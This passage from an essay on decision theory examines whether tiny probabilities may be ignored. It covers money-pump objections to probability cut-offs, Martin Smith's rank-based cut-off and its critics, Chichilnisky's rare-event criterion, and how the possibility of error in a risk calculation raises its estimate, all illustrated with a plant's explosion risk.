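Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, uses long series of decisions to defend expected value more generally. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people will prefer to maximise expected value every time if they think about the whole series to which a decision belongs. This is convincing for risks near Buffon's limit, which a large company or a government faces often enough for the average to matter, but much less convincing for the devil's last ticket. Even a billion choices, each with one chance in 10^21 of paying off, leave only about one chance in a trillion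 that any of them will. Losses also cannot average out if the first disaster would destroy everyone, since nobody would be left to make the remaining choices.

### Paying for what was free

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who round small probabilities down to zero violate Continuity and Independence, two axioms of expected utility theory, and that others can therefore exploit them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* explains the general method, which is to show that someone who breaks a supposed rule of rationality would, in some situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face.

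Continuity fails at the cut-off. If a prize has exactly the lowest probability that counts, mixing in even the slightest chance of something else lowers the prize's probability below the cut-off, so the prize is ignored.

A cut-off violates independence, the condition on mixed gambles that Giang and Shenoy's rule also fails to meet in full. The original plant is an example. Its valve has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking and, if it sticks, there is a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion. Suppose an explosion costs 1,000,000, repairing a stuck valve costs 100, and the operator ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

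If the valve sticks, the probability of an explosion is well above the cut-off and the expected loss is 10,000, so the operator will pay for the repair. Before anyone knows whether it will stick, however, the probability of an explosion is only 1 in 10,000, so the operator ignores it. The future repair then seems to have an expected cost of 1 and no benefit. The operator would therefore pay a mechanic 0.5 now for a binding promise to refuse the job later, even though the operator could go without the repair for free by not ordering it.

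The operator could save the 0.5 by resolving now not to order a repair and sticking to that. But if the valve then stuck, the operator would have to turn down a repair that costs 100 and removes an expected loss of 10,000. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the argument from Independence does undermine the case for ignoring small probabilities. She adds that some of this discussion also applies to other views that violate Independence.

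Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who gives a state probability zero won't bet on it at any odds, which is odd. An operator who ignores the chance of an explosion would turn down insurance that paid 1,000,000 if one happened, even for a premium of 0.01.

### A cut-off set by ranks

Martin Smith proposes keeping the cut-off but setting it with ranks. His ranks measure how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. A death caused by a drive to the shops would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but the draw of the one marked ticket in a lottery would not, because some ticket had to be drawn. These degrees of abnormality obey the laws of ranking functions. The agent discards every outcome with a rank above some threshold t, then calculates expected utility for the rest with ordinary probabilities.

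With t = 2, the operator considers the possibility of an explosion in the original plant example and makes the same choice as under expected utility in every row. With t = 1, the operator ignores that possibility, as under the belief-only rule, and runs the plant however large the loss would be.

The combination works well for lotteries. Smith imagines a "death lottery" that kills an innocent person if one marked ticket comes up. With enough tickets, a probability cut-off lets the agent ignore the victim, but a rank cut-off never does, because every ticket has rank 0. The combination also avoids exaggerating the risk, as ranks alone did for the plant with one defective valve among 10,000. The possibility that valve 17 is defective stays in the calculation, but with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so an operator who would lose 100 in an explosion won't pay 1 to check it.

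Smith's main argument for ranks is that they solve the problem of division. Under the minimum law, an explosion has the same rank as its most normal cause. If the explosion is normal enough to count, at least one of its causes is too, so dividing the danger into separate causes cannot make all of it disappear. Finer descriptions can still change the calculation by removing the more abnormal causes, but Smith proves that these changes eventually stop.

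This defence requires the ranks to be real ranks, not rounded probabilities. At ε = 0.01, a 1 in 2,000 chance of an explosion has rank 1, but each of its ten parts, at 1 in 20,000, has rank 2. With t = 1, an operator who converts the total probability to a rank will inspect, while one who converts each part separately will run the plant, as in the table. A ranking function rules out this inconsistency, but it doesn't guarantee that the explosion has the right rank.

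Smith acknowledges that the minimum law also creates a difficulty. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Each support has passed its tests, so its failure would be highly abnormal, and by the minimum law the fall of the roof would be highly abnormal too. If each support has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of falling, yet someone deciding whether to live there would be allowed to ignore that risk. Smith leaves the problem open. He points out that a probability cut-off does no better, because one can divide the fall of the roof into outcomes whose probabilities are below any limit. That is true of a simple cut-off, but tail discounting would count the risk of the roof falling.

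Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson also objected in 2024 that risks add up, which Smith's account doesn't allow. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) replies that a different interpretation of his account, especially of what it means for a risk to be maximal, avoids such criticisms to an extent. But to protect the person under the roof, an interpretation would have to treat twenty small risks together as greater than one of them, and the minimum law doesn't allow that.

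Repeated choices are therefore a worse problem for ranks than for probabilities. With a probability cut-off, the company with 100,000 plants can avoid ignoring the risk by applying the cut-off to the whole series, where the chance of an explosion is 99.3%. This doesn't work with ranks, because an explosion somewhere in the series has the same rank as an explosion at one particular plant.

The money pump also works against rank cut-offs, but not against every rule that uses ranks. With t = 1, the operator ignores the explosion at first, when it has rank 2, and considers it once the valve sticks and its rank falls to 1. The operator would therefore pay the mechanic to refuse the job, as before. Under Wilson's calculus, the operator can compare the acts world by world. Both the cost of the repair and the danger it removes are one order smaller before the valve sticks than afterwards, so the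 repair is worth having at both times. Likely dominance doesn't reverse the operator's preference either, because learning that the valve is stuck lowers the ranks of "repairing does better" and "not repairing does better" by the same amount. An operator who follows likely dominance refuses the repair at both times, which is consistent but still a bad decision.

Rank cut-offs are also timid, even though one step of rank at ε = 0.01 is a hundredfold drop in probability. If the ranks come from probabilities, a tiny change in probability can move a disaster across the border between two ranks. If the ranks measure abnormality instead, two disasters with exactly the same probability can fall on different sides of the cut-off.

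Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that Smith's theory lets people refuse free protection. If two paints for a playground differ only in that one would cause cancer in children with some extremely abnormal condition, the theory permits either. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility. This solves the problem when the safer paint costs nothing extra, but not when it costs a penny more, because the two options are then no longer tied.

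Another objection is that the most extreme dangers are often the most abnormal. For example, buildings can give off radon, a radioactive gas, and the highest levels are both the most harmful and the most abnormal. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high reading in a particular building would need no special explanation if we knew only that levels are low on average, but it would need one if tests had already cleared the building's materials.

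Smith accepts that his theory can let people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks it should. A driver going to one of two grocery shops might hit a diplomat's car and indirectly set off a nuclear war, but Smith thinks the choice of shop should depend on distance and prices. Most people would agree, but the theory also permits ignoring any other disaster above the threshold, whether its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10^21. It also permits choosing by ordinary expected utility, so an operator who discards the explosion at t = 1 may either inspect or run the plant when the loss is 1,000,000.

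### Does expected utility neglect rare events?

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky made the opposite complaint in 2000, that expected utility gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. She blamed an axiom of continuity. Suppose act f is better than act g, and f is then changed so that it leads to a fixed disaster if a certain event occurs. The axiom requires that the changed act still be better than g once the event is small enough, for any series of events that shrink towards nothing.

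Chichilnisky calls a criterion insensitive to rare events if, for every comparison, there is some probability below which changing the outcomes in an event can't reverse the ranking. Expected utility meets this condition. Suppose f's expected utility exceeds g's by m, and let B be the largest possible difference in utility between two outcomes. Changing f's outcomes in an event of probability p lowers its expected utility by at most p × B, so f stays ahead if p is below m/B. In the plant example, running beats inspecting by 1 if there is no danger, and an explosion lowers utility by 1,000,000. An explosion with a probability below 1 in 1,000,000 therefore can't change the choice.

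She proposed a criterion with two parts:

value of an act = λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × rare part,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The rare part depends only on what happens in events of arbitrarily small probability. Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an act's utility settles down to some figure in later and later states, the rare part can be that figure.

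Suppose running the plant loses nothing in the first thirty states and 1,000,000 in every later state. The probability of a loss is about 1 in a billion, and the expected loss is about 0.001. If λ is 0.99, the rare part adds a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000,000, so the operator should pay up to about 10,000 for protection.

The criterion responds to this catastrophe, but not to how rare it is. If the losses began after the three-hundredth state instead, the operator should still pay about 10,000. If the loss occurred only in the thirty-first state, with a probability of about 1 in 2 billion, the rare part would be zero, because no single state affects it. The original plant has only three possible worlds, so the rare part does not apply there and the choice depends on expected utility alone.

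A defender of expected utility can also reply that the theory doesn't neglect the explosion, because it weights every risk in proportion to its probability. Any risk can change a choice if the acts are otherwise close enough in expected utility. The limit of 1 in 1,000,000 is the probability at which the expected loss equals the price of the inspection. If the loss were 100 times greater, the limit would be 1 in 100 million.

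Chichilnisky's complaint assumes that losses have a limit, so a small enough probability never matters, while the complaint about fanaticism assumes that they have none, so a large enough loss can make any probability matter. Without a limit, expected utility may also fail to give an answer at all. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that for someone who adds up value impartially across all lives, expected value theory may be unable to compare any two options that people actually face. He considers a risk-sensitive theory as one possible solution.

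### When the calculation may be wrong

All of this assumes that the tiny probabilities are correct. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculation of a very small risk may be less reliable than the risk is small. If A means that the calculation is sound, the probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A).

A risk calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound. Suppose engineers calculate that a plant has a 1 in a billion chance of exploding. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, and if they have, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100. The chance that they have made an error and the plant explodes is then 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the engineers' figure. If an explosion would cost 1,000,000, the expected loss rises from 0.001 to about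 10, and an inspection that costs 1 becomes worth buying.

Serious errors do happen. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

So a reported probability of 1 in a billion is rarely a good reason to ignore a danger, even for someone who accepts a cut-off. If the cut-off is 1 in a million, the engineers' figure is far below it, but the corrected figure is above it. A more precise calculation that cut the engineers' figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the corrected figure unless it also made an error less likely.

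Some philosophers have used the possibility of error to argue for giving small probabilities less weight. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* responds to fanaticism in this way. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a man has just given up his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward, and a friend advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. If nobody can tell a probability of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, that is a reason to treat the two alike, but not to treat either as zero, because an uncertain probability that might be higher than one thinks has an average above zero.

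Ranks handle the engineers' error well. At ε = 0.01, their figure for an explosion has rank 4, an error has rank 1, and an explosion given an error also has rank 1. The explosion's rank is therefore the lower of 4 and 1 + 1, which is 2, and this matches its corrected probability of 1 in 100,000. Taking the minimum loses almost nothing because one of the two probabilities being added is much larger than the other. The operator can't raise the rank above 2 just by refining the calculation and would have to disbelieve more firmly that the engineers made an error.

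But the operator must still include the possibility of error. An operator who assigns rank 4 straight from the engineers' report will go as wrong as one who takes a probability straight from it. Ranks also don't add up possible errors, just as they don't add up the plant's many hazards. If the argument for safety relies on 100 independent calculations, each as fallible as the engineers' one, the total risk is nearly 1 in 1,000, and the explosion should have rank 1, not 2.
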